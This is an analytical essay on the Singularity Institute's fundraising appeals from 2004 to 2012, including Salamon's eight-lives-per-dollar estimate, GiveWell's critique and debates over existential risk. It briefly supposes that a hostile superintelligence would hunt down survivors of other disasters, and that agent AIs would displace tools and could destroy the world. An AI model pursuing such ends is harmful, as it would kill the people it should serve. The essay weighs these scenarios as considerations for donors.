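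(The copies of these appeals on the institute's website, including MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!*, now use its later name even inside Tallinn's quotation. The LessWrong copy, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, has the original wording.)

In mid-2011 the institute asked for another $125,000. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) mainly listed past and planned work. Since the start of 2010 the institute had run several conferences and a rationality training camp, published seven research papers and helped the philosopher David Chalmers with a paper on the Singularity. The appeal ended with a quotation from Peter Thiel, who called the institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy" because a little money could make a big difference there.

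Leverage in Thiel's sense is the effect of a donation relative to its size. To turn that into a claim about lives, a donor would also need to know how many lives depend on the outcome and how much the institute's work changes the odds. Neither figure appears in the appeal. The institute did promise to publish "well-researched documents" arguing that reducing existential risk is the best use of charitable money.

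That promise was still unfulfilled at the end of the year, when Louie (2011) posted the institute's next appeal on LessWrong, *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. The appeal gave a new list of achievements, repeated Tallinn's quotation, and included the same case for optimal philanthropy among the plans for the coming year. One reader complained that the page undersold the institute, since the first plan it listed was the Summit, which roughly paid for itself and so would not benefit from an extra dollar. He thought a donation page should explain from scratch why the institute was the best place for someone's charity money, and he posted his own draft of one in the discussion.

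None of the appeals in this table includes a number of lives, current or future.

| Announced | Drive | Sum sought from donors | Main reasons for giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2004 | Challenge Grant | $10,000 | Smarter minds would solve humanitarian problems |
| December 2009 | Research Challenge | $100,000 | Lower odds of extinction, good returns |
| December 2010 | Tallinn-Evans | $125,000 | Expected benefit per dollar, only one chance |
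| Mid-2011 | Summer Challenge | $125,000 | Achievements and plans, leverage |
| End of 2011 | Year-end drive | $100,000 | Achievements and plans, only one chance |

Of its official documents from 2011, the Singularity Institute's Strategic Plan probably came closest to the cosmic theme, offering the prospect of "unprecedented well-being to Earth and beyond".

The 2009 and 2010 drives both reached their targets. The institute told donors that a match would double their impact, but this is true only if the sponsors would otherwise have kept their money and other donors would not have used up the match anyway. Small donations also helped the institute legally, because an American public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from the general public. The institute therefore had a reason to want many small donors even when a few rich ones could cover its budget.

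### Whether the institute needed the money

In response to the year-end appeal, a reader brought up as a bad sign that Karnofsky had been told in the February 2011 interview that the institute had no immediate plans for more funding. Muehlhauser replied that Jasen Murray, who had given most of the answers, had not represented the institute's positions well, and that the institute had since published a strategic plan. Louie went further, writing that Murray had only been running a summer programme for students, that Karnofsky had picked him without asking, and that calling it an interview with the institute was "a complete lie".

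Karnofsky answered in the same thread. He had written to ask Vassar whom he should meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Afterwards Murray asked him to show the notes to Vassar and to Willey, the chief operating officer. Both sent corrections, and Karnofsky made them. In the published notes, GiveWell (2011) also mentions corrections from Murray and Willey. Louie thanked Karnofsky and admitted that he hadn't known any of this.

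The interview was a fair record of what the institute was willing to say in early 2011, even if its leaders later regretted it. The answer looks less odd given that the Tallinn-Evans drive had closed on 20 January with $250,000 for the year's operations, including the match, which was about half the institute's annual budget. A charity in that position may really have no immediate use for more money. But donors who had read in December 2009 that lack of money was limiting the work, and then in December 2011 that the drive was only 20% full, had good reason to ask what had changed in between, which no estimate of the value of the future could explain.

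### Staff answers on LessWrong

Staff were more willing to give numbers when donors asked them direct questions, though not always. In 2009 a LessWrong reader with $1,000 to donate asked Yudkowsky why he should choose the institute over the SENS Foundation, a charity that funds research into stopping ageing. The reader had given SENS about six times as much so far. He thought Friendly AI would do more good but that SENS would probably succeed sooner, saving many lives and perhaps keeping him alive until a Friendly AI arrived.

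Yudkowsky was reluctant to answer. He explained that he regarded SENS as an ally and usually avoided making this kind of pitch, since each organisation benefited from the other's good publicity. He passed the question on to Vassar or Salamon. His 2002 message gave him an easy reply, that a large enough future outweighs even the end of ageing for everyone now alive. He apparently held it back out of tact towards a friendly charity, not because he doubted the argument.

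Salamon answered with a rough estimate of eight current lives saved per dollar, and mentioned the much larger number of future lives only in brackets. Most of her reply was about papers, talks and research assistants.

Other staff comments invoked the cosmic scale directly, such as Yudkowsky's remark that future intergalactic civilisations would find the institute's budget stupid. Carl Shulman brought up space settlement in the discussion of the 2011 year-end appeal, partly as a warning. He wrote that, to a total utilitarian, the chance of enormous future populations multiplies the value of reducing existential risk and of anything else that makes survival even slightly more likely, perhaps including vaccinations in Africa. By that reasoning, the size of the future alone did not give donors a reason to choose the institute over other causes.

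### Muehlhauser's reply to GiveWell

Muehlhauser made the fullest use of Bostrom by anyone at the institute in July 2012, when he answered Karnofsky's critique in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He began by asking why many people consider existential risk humanity's most important problem, said he could hardly put it better than Bostrom, and quoted him for several paragraphs.

The number in the quotation is Bostrom's Earth-only total of 10^16 lives. (The quotation also gives 10^18 lives for the same case, which must be a slip for 10^18 years of life.) Muehlhauser mentioned the rest of the galaxy and simulated minds only in a bracketed remark of his own, noting that they make the numbers much bigger. He also left out the tiny reductions in risk that Bostrom multiplied by such totals in his 2013 article. Muehlhauser wrote that he was appealing to people who care about future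 generations and think an existential catastrophe this century is plausible.

Muehlhauser addressed a narrower audience than Salamon, whose estimate of current lives could persuade someone who cared only about people now alive. He wrote that he had much to say to people who don't care about future people, but no space to say it there. The institute's most prominent defence therefore left out the version of its case that didn't depend on the long future, and a reader could easily have concluded that no such version existed.

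Bostrom's numbers supported only the first step. Muehlhauser still had to argue that AI was the most important existential risk and that the institute could reduce it more efficiently than others. His first reason for putting AI ahead was that a Friendly AI could prevent every other catastrophe and secure a good future for several billion years, while making biotechnology or nanotechnology safe would only give humanity a few years or decades before the next danger. The argument from future lives needs a claim like this to answer Thorstad's later objection, but Muehlhauser gave it only two sentences.

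He also thought AI would probably be the first existential risk humanity faced, and that it was more likely than other disasters to kill everyone. Some people would survive a nuclear war or an engineered virus in bunkers, but a hostile superintelligence could go looking for them. He contrasted extinction with a catastrophe that left "merely billions dead". The word "merely" is shocking unless one accepts the premise it follows from, that nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born. Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 1999, when he classed billions of deaths as a partial failure.

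Muehlhauser agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that many of Karnofsky's complaints about its past competence were valid. He also wrote that if somebody started a more effective and equally flexible organisation to reduce AI risk, the institute should probably close and try to send its donors there. So someone who accepted everything he quoted from Bostrom might still have waited for a better charity.

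Five months later, the institute opened its next drive without any of this. The introduction to *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute* (2012) announced a match of up to $115,000, directed newcomers to a short research summary, and reminded LessWrong members that the institute maintained their forum and its paid staff had written much of the core content. The last point appealed to readers' gratitude for something they already used, which is an ordinary reason to give to a charity.

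### What supporters said for it

Supporters relied on astronomical stakes most heavily when arguing with sceptics. The clearest example is Paul Crowley's comment under GiveWell's 2010 post. He based his case for existential risk charities almost entirely on total utility, so he needed very little information about the charity. Muehlhauser quoted larger numbers, but he also made claims about AI and his organisation that a critic could check or dispute.

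The supporters who were giving money tended to talk about other things. Kaj Sotala, a former visiting fellow who posted the Tallinn-Evans appeal on LessWrong, added that the institute was finally starting to produce papers and that readers should give it money to continue. Most replies just stated an amount, such as $500 in place of a new laptop, $100 from a student, or a cheque for $13,200. A member called Rain gave $2,700, his entire bank balance, which set off a long argument about whether this was rational.

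Rain explained that he had a secure job, investments and relatives who could help him. The others then discussed an imaginary donor, John, who had only the job. One commenter supposed a 3% chance that John would lose it, and valued the $2,700 donation at 27 units of utility and John's resulting hardship at minus 300. By that estimate, giving everything away was the better choice. Another commenter thought that most people would rate eviction and ruined credit as far worse than minus 300.

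These numbers are hard to reconcile with astronomical stakes. In this calculation, one person's financial trouble counts eleven times as much as the donation, although at Salamon's rate the donation would save more than 21,000 current lives, before counting future ones. Someone who believed that figure would have had no reason to discuss John's rent. Another member did point out that anyone who gave the institute $10,000 for altruistic reasons must already think the donation better than saving a child's life in a poor country. That claim is much smaller than Bostrom's, but it seems to have satisfied most people in the thread.

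## Expected lives saved per dollar

Anna Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar is the institute's best-known figure for what a donation could achieve. It counts only people who were alive when she made it, so it doesn't depend on Bostrom's huge totals of future lives. If the figure is even roughly right, a donor doesn't need the astronomical waste argument to prefer the institute to a charity that vaccinates children.

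### Salamon's calculation

Salamon presented the calculation at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009, in a talk titled "How much it matters to know what matters: A back of the envelope calculation" (Orban, 2009, *Singularity Summit 2009*). Much of the talk was about how to make decisions. According to a sceptical report by The New Atlantis (2009), a journal about technology and society, she complained that people act out of roles and habits when they should be pursuing goals. For example, she said, they will spend four years in medical school without doing basic research on salaries. She proposed writing down rough estimates and using them to choose, and AI was her main example.

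The LessWrong post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* lists the four probabilities she used:

- Somebody eventually builds an advanced AI, before humanity dies out some other way: 80%.
- The AI kills everyone if nobody has developed safeguards: 80%.
- People manage to develop safeguards: 40%.
- Current work is what saves us: 30%.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.077$$

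which Salamon seems to have rounded down to 7%.

The 7% is the chance that AI would otherwise kill everyone but work already under way prevents it. The reporter for The New Atlantis mistook it for the risk from AI, guessing that she meant a 7% chance of the world ending. Her first two numbers give a 64% chance that AI would kill everyone if nobody developed safeguards. By her estimates, there is still a 38% chance that AI kills everyone because no safeguards arrive in time (0.64 × 0.6).

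Salamon took 7 per cent of 7 billion people, or 490 million expected lives, and divided that by the work needed to save them. This came to about 800 lives for half a day of somebody's time. A reader quoted a transcript of her remarks under the summer appeal of the Singularity Institute (2011): "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." The same point was on the slide behind her.

In her LessWrong comment to the reader with $1,000, she applied the rate to the institute itself, as a figure she "might very crudely ballpark". Some defenders later argued that the talk had been about reducing AI risk in general, of which the institute's research was only one part. They may be right about the talk, but her comment was about the institute specifically.

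### Her warnings

Salamon told her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guessed figures. She advised them to recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high. This fit the rest of the talk, which recommended writing down even a bad number to see what to improve. She estimated that half a day spent thinking about the problem was worth as much as a $100 donation.

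She then weakened the warning by adding that she had discussed the estimate with many people and that the bargain seemed robust. If AI improved gradually instead of suddenly, she said, the result might be ten times lower but would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the figure was uncertain by a factor of about ten.

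Four years later, after a critic had published the figure of eight lives per dollar by itself, Luke Muehlhauser said that he definitely disagreed with the claim that the estimate was robust. Salamon agreed, and said the issue now seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009. Her estimate of how much a donation could reduce AI risk was lower, "though still high", and she would not call any particular calculation robust. She gave no new number in her comment.

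### Working backwards from eight lives

The figures below are worked out backwards from Salamon's result of eight lives per dollar and are not her own.

Eight lives out of 7 billion is a reduction in the risk of extinction of about 1.1 in a billion for each dollar:

$$\frac{8}{7 \times 10^9} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-9}$$

If every dollar did equally well, the whole 7% would cost

$$\frac{0.07}{1.1 \times 10^{-9}} \approx \$61\text{ million}$$

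The figure of 800 lives per half day gives a similar result. Saving 490 million lives at that rate would take about 612,000 half days, or some 1,200 years of full-time work at 250 working days a year. The two rates also value half a day's work at $100, or about $50,000 a year. That is realistic pay for the institute's staff, since GiveWell recorded salaries between $36,000 and $80,000. The estimate therefore depends on the four probabilities and a fifth input, the total amount of work over which to share the credit. This input is as important as the other four because the estimate is inversely proportional to it.

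$61 million is very little for a 7% chance of preventing human extinction. At this rate, raising humanity's chances by 0.001%, Yudkowsky's example from 2002, would cost less than $9,000. Still, $61 million was about 120 times what the institute spent in a year, so Salamon wasn't claiming that its current budget was enough to save the world.

A commenter on the Singularity Institute's 2011 appeal did a similar calculation. He wrote that saving eight lives per dollar meant each dollar had a one in a billion chance of averting extinction, so doubling the organisation's budget for a year would have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance. This didn't sound obviously crazy to him, though it was more than he would grant an organisation merely for claiming to reduce extinction risk. Another commenter had reached much the same figure and did not think a credible method could give a result ten or more times lower.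 A third commenter thought a back-of-the-envelope calculation that produced such a number was probably wrong. Peter Wildeford called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and wrote that he would give his money to the institute if the claim was true.

The first reader's framing is more useful to a donor than Salamon's, because people have some experience of judging what an organisation might do with another half a million dollars, but none of judging a one-in-a-billion chance. Still, the same estimate can seem modest when stated as 1 in 2,000 and absurd when stated as eight lives per dollar, and neither impression is evidence of whether it is right.

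Salamon's figure is also an average over all the work, not an estimate for the marginal dollar. Early money might do more than the average if almost nobody else is working on the problem, or much less if the main shortage is of people who can do the research. In her comment, she described the institute as strongly limited by money and wrote that $1,000 would buy nearly a month of work from someone like its summer fellows. This is evidence of what the money would buy, but not of how much a month of such work reduces the risk.

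Counting future people makes the result much larger. With Bostrom's Earth-only total of 10^16 lives, the same 1.1-in-a-billion reduction in risk would save about 11 million lives per dollar. In *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, her other talk at the Summit, Salamon put the stakes at 6.7 billion lives plus everyone who might descend from them. She chose the smaller figure, which excludes future people, for her headline estimate.

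Even the smaller figure may unintentionally include some future people. If the dangerous AI were 50 years away, about 2.7 billion people would die of other causes first, at the rate of 150,000 deaths a day, and most of them would be people who were alive in 2009. If it were 100 years away, almost none of the original 7 billion would be left to save. The institute's supporters thought anything from 20 to 100 years was possible. "Current lives" is nearly accurate for an AI 20 years away, but at 100 years the calculation is about people who were not yet born in 2009, and somebody with a person-affecting view has little reason to accept it.

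### The input nobody could measure

Since Salamon's method only multiplies and divides, halving any one probability halves the answer. How much an input matters therefore depends on how far it could be from the truth. She set all four probabilities fairly high, so raising them all to 100% would increase the result only 13-fold, while lowering them could reduce it by much more. The table changes one input at a time. The lower values are illustrations that nobody in the debate proposed.

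| Input | Salamon's value | Lower chance or higher cost | Lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds advanced AI | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| It kills everyone without safeguards | 80% | 5% | 0.5 |
| People manage safeguards | 40% | 5% | 1 |
| Current work is decisive | 30% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Cost of all the work (implied) | $61 million | $10 billion | 0.05 |

Making any one of these five assumptions more pessimistic still leaves a very good charity. Making all five more pessimistic gives about one life saved per $3 million, which would make it a bad charity. A person could reasonably hold all five pessimistic views, and people who hold one may well hold the others, because somebody who thinks the problem is very hard will expect both a higher cost and a smaller contribution from early work.

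The last two rows of the table affect the result most and are the hardest to check. Current work is decisive if humanity survives with it and would have died out without it. A vaccine charity can compare children's deaths in districts where it works with deaths in districts where it doesn't. The institute could count its papers and conference guests, but it had no way to compare humanity's fate with and without its work. The outcome would also be known decades too late to guide the donor, and only if humanity survived.

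Each probability must also be conditional on the earlier ones. The 40% has to be the chance of developing safeguards in the cases where AI would otherwise kill everyone. Safeguards are probably hardest to develop in those cases, so treating 40% as the chance of success in general would make the estimate too high.

Readers of *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* criticized its guesses. One wrote that a statement like "Probability that AI will kill us = 80%" had no content at all, and that even a superficial comparison with similar past cases was more objective than a number somebody had made up. The post's writer replied that he wouldn't mind if all the numbers were a lot smaller, because he cared more about the shape of the problem.

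He objected to the structure of Salamon's estimate. He gave a 20% chance that intelligence is a clean concept that a designer could reason about with proofs, and a 60% chance that it is messy and depends on its surroundings, as fitness does in biology. For the clean case he kept Salamon's 7%. For the messy case he used lower probabilities (70%, 80%, 30% and 20%), which multiply to about 3%. Weighted by the likelihood he gave each case, work on clean AI was worth 1.4 percentage points and work on messy AI 1.8, a small difference for such a rough calculation.

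But the institute worked only on the clean kind. If that work helps only in the clean case, Salamon's estimate falls from eight lives saved per dollar to 1.6. The writer also feared that the institute's work could discourage people from working on the safety of messy systems, so a donation might even cause a net loss of lives. On his numbers, raising the risk in the messy case by 2.3 percentage points would cancel the whole gain. Other readers saw no reason why one kind of research should suppress the other, and one thought the institute was right to choose the kind that universities neglected. The objection is still important because Salamon multiplied only positive numbers, so her method could never have shown that a donation would do more harm than good.

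### The safety-culture model

A second estimate appeared on LessWrong in 2011, in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. Its writer had spent an evening at a rationality training camp working out with others what a dollar could do about AI risk. They imagined that one researcher, chosen at random from the field, would have the key insight that makes advanced AI possible, and that humanity would survive if that researcher took safety seriously and die out otherwise. The way to help would then be to persuade as many researchers as possible to take safety seriously, and the writer thought many would be open to good papers in the right journals.

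The formula needs only three inputs. A is the risk from AI, R is the share of researchers whom 100 good papers would persuade, and C is the cost of one paper. The cut in risk per dollar is then

$$\frac{A \times R}{100 \times C} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{100 \times 100{,}000} = 3 \times 10^{-9}$$

The writer multiplied this by 7 billion people and reported "a little over two" lives per dollar, but the correct figure is 21. In the model, 100 papers cost $10 million and persuade 30% of researchers, which reduces a 10% risk by 3 percentage points. Three per cent of 7 billion people is 210 million lives, or 21 per dollar. Commenters on the post raised many objections to the model, but nobody corrected the multiplication.

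The factor of ten seems not to have mattered much to readers, because both answers were far beyond anything an ordinary charity could offer. The writer was suspicious of such an enormous number and looked for something that would reduce it. He thought it would take a further penalty of at least 1,000 before the strategy stopped being an extraordinarily good deal, and he couldn't find one. At two lives per dollar, a penalty of 1,000 would bring the cost to about $480 per life, close to what people then thought the best charities achieved. At 21 lives per dollar, the cost would be only $48, so by his own standard the penalty needed to be about ten times larger.

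Readers soon proposed large penalties. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that caring about safety is enough. He argued that a researcher who knows how to build a dangerous AI doesn't automatically know how to build a friendly one, and that concern is easy to show, because "you just put on a look of grave concern." At most, persuasion might make the researcher give up, and then the next person in line would build the machine. He thought academic persuasion would only gain a little time. Others answered that persuaded academics might start working on Friendly AI themselves, and that universities had far more clever people than the institute would ever employ.

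Guy Srinivasan, one of the donors who backed that summer's matching drive, tried to quantify these objections. He cut the value by a factor of 10 because holding back the first researcher gains only a delay if somebody else is likely to have the same insight soon. He then guessed that only 2% of the persuaded researchers would be careful enough to have an even chance of success. Another 10% would have one chance in ten, and the rest about one in a hundred. The average chance is 3%, which reduces the value by a further factor of about 30. The two corrections together reduce 21 lives per dollar to 0.07, or one life for about $14. Another reader applied a penalty of 1,000 because a general AI could think of countless ways to overpower people and would need to succeed only once. This penalty overlaps with Srinivasan's second correction, so it would be wrong to multiply all three corrections together.

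Another commenter questioned the 10% risk figure. Why not 0.000001%, he asked, in which case it would be far better to build wells in Africa? With that figure, the model gives one life saved per $480,000 or so. His number was ten million times smaller than the writer's, and neither of them gave an argument for the figure they chose. Most people who had looked into the question would probably have found 10% more reasonable, but the model can't be used to decide between the two.

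Of the three inputs, only the cost of a paper was close to observable. The Oxford group put the cost of a researcher at about $100,000 a year. The institute's revenue from 2008 to 2010 comes to about $130,000 for each paper it listed, although that money also paid for many other things. So $100,000 could easily be too low for a good paper in a leading computer science journal, but probably not by a factor of a hundred.

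The share of researchers whom the papers would persuade was a guess. Showing researchers a few papers and asking whether they had changed their minds could have tested part of it, but wouldn't have shown how many of those who agreed would later slow down or abandon a successful project. One reader asked for a historical case of someone funding a batch of papers to get a discipline to pay attention to a subject. The only suggestion was the tobacco industry, and the person who suggested it didn't know how much difference the money had made.

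One commenter explained that a couple of the camp's participants had drafted the model and that the institute did not advocate it. A participant who had criticised it at the camp argued that companies and armies will be in a hurry, so reckless projects are more likely to come first than cautious ones. Choosing a researcher at random therefore makes things look too safe, he said. He added that many of the same assumptions would also exaggerate the chances of a small team building Friendly AI on its own, as Yudkowsky hoped to do. The writer of the post accepted that the model overestimated the benefit but did not believe it was off by orders of magnitude. He still planned to write about AI safety, and to donate to the institute if he became very rich.

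### What GiveWell's charities cost

For comparison, GiveWell estimated in 2009 that donations to VillageReach, which helps deliver vaccines to rural clinics in Mozambique, would save lives for under $1,000 each. In reply to Salamon's comment, a LessWrong reader wrote that eight lives per dollar was at least 1,500 times better than the best of GiveWell's life-saving charities. A ratio of 1,500 implies that those charities spent about $190 per life, close to the $200 that the philosopher Peter Singer was quoting in the same year. At $1,000 per life, eight lives per dollar would be 8,000 times better.

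| Estimate | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-culture model, multiplied correctly | 21 | 5 cents |
| Salamon, 2009 | 8 | 13 cents |
| Safety-culture model, as reported | 2 | 48 cents |
| Safety-culture model, after Srinivasan's cuts | 0.07 | $14 |
| GiveWell on VillageReach, 2009 | Over 0.001 | Under $1,000 |
| GiveWell on the Against Malaria Foundation, about 2011 | 0.0006 | $1,600 |

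GiveWell had considered the VillageReach estimate reasonable partly because it contained so many conservative assumptions. In 2012 GiveWell re-examined the charity's pilot project and was no longer confident that the project had caused the improvement in vaccination rates. By then its estimate for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, was about $1,600 per life saved. GiveWell correctly expected that figure to rise too.

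As the estimated cost of saving a life through ordinary charities rose, the institute's apparent lead grew. But the same revisions are a reason to doubt the institute's figure. GiveWell had a pilot project, vaccination records and staff whose job was to check them, and it still found that it had been too optimistic. Salamon had none of these, so her estimate was probably less accurate than GiveWell's. GiveWell later made a statistical argument that the rougher such an estimate is, the less it should be trusted.

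An 8,000-fold lead leaves a great deal of room for error. To match a charity that saves a life for $1,000, the institute has to cut the risk of extinction by only about 1.4 in ten trillion per dollar donated. At its budget of around $500,000, a year of its work would have to lower the risk by one part in 14 million. Salamon's figure implies a cut of about one part in 1,750.

A donor who counts only current lives can think Salamon's estimate was a thousand times too high and still prefer the institute. If it was 100,000 times too high, that donor would do better to fund mosquito nets. The debate produced no measurement that could distinguish these two cases. Only a donor who also counts future lives can ignore the difference, because with 10^16 of them, even the lower figure would mean more than a hundred expected lives saved per dollar.

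## From the size of the future to the choice of a charity

Counting future lives makes every charity that reduces the risk of extinction look enormously good, so it can't help a donor choose between them. Suppose the future will hold N lives if humanity survives, and a dollar cuts the risk of extinction by Δp_A at one charity and by Δp_B at another. The ratio of the expected gains is

$$\frac{\Delta p_A \times N}{\Delta p_B \times N} = \frac{\Delta p_A}{\Delta p_B}$$

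and N drops out. Whether the future holds 10^16 lives or 10^52, the better charity is the one that reduces the risk more per dollar.

A LessWrong reader who started from Bostrom's numbers and ended up donating to the institute therefore had to believe four other things as well:

- AI is the leading existential risk.
- People can do useful work on it now.
- The institute does that work well.
- Another dollar would let it do more.

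Someone who doubts any of these can accept everything Bostrom wrote and still give elsewhere.

### Ageing, malaria and later lives

The LessWrong reader who asked Yudkowsky in 2009 to choose between the institute and the SENS Foundation also argued for ageing research on the grounds that extra money would almost certainly speed it up by putting more people to work in laboratories.

A rough comparison in current lives shows how much the choice between SENS and the institute depends on Salamon's estimate. About 150,000 people die every day, or 1.7 per second. At Salamon's rate, $1,000 given to the institute saves 8,000 lives. To match that, SENS would have to bring the end of ageing forward by about 77 minutes for every $1,000, even if ageing caused every death. A billion dollars would then bring it forward by nearly 150 years, which is hard to believe. But if Salamon's rate was 100 times too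 high, SENS would need only 46 seconds per $1,000, or about a year and a half per billion dollars, which is at least imaginable.

One member thought GiveWell's charities probably did better than SENS at adding years to the lives of people now alive, because infectious disease in poor countries is cheap to prevent. He wasn't sure, because China and India are ageing and diseases of old age may soon cause most of the world's deaths. Another member couldn't believe that SENS would stay short of money when it could offer rich donors a longer life.

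Ranking causes this way also requires a view on how much later lives count. Yudkowsky rejected discount rates in pure preferences, meaning that he saw no reason to care less about a benefit merely because it comes later. A commenter on his post *Against Discount Rates* corrected a calculation that shows why, reducing the result by a factor of ten. At 5% a year, somebody living 408 years ago would have valued one life in their own time as highly as 1.2 billion lives today. Another commenter asked what Yudkowsky would use instead of a discount rate, and whether people who manage global catastrophic risks should use none at all.

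A supporter of the institute argued elsewhere on the forum that discounting wouldn't change the ranking. If all the future lives were 300 years away, a 5% rate would divide their value by 2.3 million, which he thought was far too little to matter. But Bostrom's Earth-only total is spread over a billion years, which at a steady 5% are worth about as much as 20 undiscounted years. The supporter's conclusion therefore depends on large populations arriving soon.

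Some readers thought uncertainty has much the same effect as discounting. This is true of a constant yearly risk of extinction, which reduces the value of later years exactly as a discount rate does. But a donor who hopes to lower that risk can't treat it as fixed.

### Why AI and not another danger

Muehlhauser put AI first mainly because a Friendly AI could deal with all the other dangers, while making biotechnology safe would only give humanity more time. This reason alone favors AI less than it seems to, because humanity could use that time to build a Friendly AI.

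Suppose there is a 5% chance that an engineered disease kills everyone before advanced AI arrives, and a 40% chance that AI then ends in disaster. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. Taking one percentage point off the disease risk adds 0.6 points to that chance, while taking one off the AI risk adds 0.95, about 1.6 times as much. But if a dollar reduced the disease risk by twice as many points as it reduced the AI risk, the donor should fund work on disease.

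Karnofsky made a similar objection in a comment replying to Muehlhauser. He wrote that the argument covered how good it would be to solve the problem but left out how likely a donor was to be able to help. Muehlhauser did also point out that few people were working on AI risk, which is some reason to expect early donations to achieve more.

Karnofsky was less sceptical of AI as a danger than his conclusions suggest. He mentioned several common doubts, including whether AI would arrive soon and whether even a very powerful one would attack people when it could bargain with them. He noted that humans would happily get rid of mosquitoes in many places, but might well prefer a deal if mosquitoes could make one. If these had been the only objections, he would have thought the institute's scenario likely enough to invest in.

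### Whether the work could start yet

Karnofsky's main objections were to the kind of work the institute proposed. He distinguished "agents", which carry out whatever action scores best, from "tools", which calculate the best action and show it to a person. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and displays one, and the driver decides whether to take it. He thought highly capable AI would probably work this way too, as nearly all software did. People could then use it to study how to build a safe agent, and it might make all earlier Friendliness theory unnecessary. Some of the institute's work reminded him of trying to design Facebook before anyone used the internet. He was over 90% confident that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

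In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser relied largely on a separate answer by Yudkowsky. They argued that tool AI and agent AI both need people who can look at a mathematical design and see what it would do in the real world. Tools would have hidden dangers, and they would not stay tools for long, because agents are more powerful and therefore worth more money. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent and destroy the world.

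One LessWrong member had suggested leaving the problem to later generations, who would understand it better, just as people today deal with epidemics better than their ancestors did. Muehlhauser gave four reasons against waiting. The core problems might take a long time to solve, partly because they need mathematical breakthroughs. Developers seem to have strong economic incentives to build AI but not to consider its risks to society. AI may not be far away. And the change might come too suddenly for people to prepare if they started late. For example, if computers became powerful enough for human-level AI long before anyone wrote the software, the first successful program could run in billions of copies almost at once.

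The reply about expertise is probably the best of these, since it doesn't require anyone to know what future AI will look like. But Karnofsky answered that a group with a narrow technical aim can promise particular results, and donors can check whether it delivers them. A group that aims broadly to reduce AI risk gives donors less to check, so they need much more confidence in its people.

His figure of 90% also weakens Salamon's estimate less than it seems to. Even if she had assumed that early work was certain to be relevant, lowering that chance to 10% would only reduce her estimate from eight lives per dollar to 0.8, still hundreds of times more than the best aid charities achieve. To defeat her case, Karnofsky needed a reason either to distrust the whole estimate or to think the work harmful, and he argued for both.

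### Karnofsky's judgement of the institute

Karnofsky considered existential risk a promising area for donors, but he did not accept that a person who cares about a cause should fund an organisation because no other is working on it. He wrote that he would be extremely wary of the institute even if he fully believed in its mission and knew of no other group with a similar one. He explained that when people guess how well a project will go, they usually think of organisations they have heard of, which tend to be the effective ones.

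He complained that the institute had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his objections. In his view, it had few impressive endorsements, and its two famous supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, seemed from their public talks to disagree with it about AI. He thought it had passed up chances to test itself by trying for achievements that outsiders would recognise. Staff and supporters seemed to him to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no results to support this. Staff also appeared to him to spend most of their time on forum posts, rationality training and other activities instead of AI theory. He regarded the 2009 theft, equal to 22% of that year's budget, as a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

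Karnofsky also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of success would be enough to justify donating. He did praise the staff's sincere wish to help the world and had a good impression of the new leadership.

A LessWrong critic who knew pure mathematics well believed that mathematicians differ in productivity by many orders of magnitude, and guessed that Friendly AI researchers would too. Since so few people had tried the work, he doubted that the institute already employed the best researchers. If he was right, the choice of researchers could matter as much as the choice of cause.

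### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser accepted much of this. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he agreed that the institute's leaders had often been "pretty irrational about organizational development" and that its endorsements were weak, mainly because nobody had tried hard to get any. He defended the forum and the conferences as necessary first steps, because the institute had to find supporters before it could hire a research team. Such a team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. He also reported that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full amount of the theft and had recovered several thousand dollars by then.

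He was blunter in the comments under Karnofsky's review. He wrote that before he joined the staff in September 2011, the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database, no detailed records of what most big projects cost, and little direct management of its employees. He added that it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the remedies were in a beginners' guide to running non-profits. He offered his list of reforms as evidence that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

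He also admitted that when he began there as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, and that he wasn't the only one. The Summer Singularity Challenge opened a few months later. Its donors couldn't have known that people inside the institute had felt this way, and they couldn't have learned it from any estimate of the value of the future.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from the same history. He said he had known that he couldn't run the organisation himself, and that steady funding had kept it going until it could afford to take a chance on Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser answered that most of the reforms had cost very little and that money had not been the obstacle. They may both be right, since donations can keep a badly run charity going whether or not anyone improves it.

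Another reader, who had watched several small charities go through the same stage, thought the institute was entirely normal. That is a fair defence of its staff but a weaker defence of donating to it, because supporters had claimed that a dollar did far more good there than almost anywhere else. Another commenter wondered whether people who had skipped the basic books on management might also have skipped the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Someone replied that the two were probably largely unrelated.

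### The institute, Oxford or a fund

Muehlhauser argued for the institute over other AI risk groups, but he saw it and the Oxford group as complementary. The institute could more easily organise dozens of part-time researchers to write a reference site on AI risk, or reach young mathematicians through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's popular fan fiction. He praised the Oxford group's work on AI and wrote that the group deserved support too.

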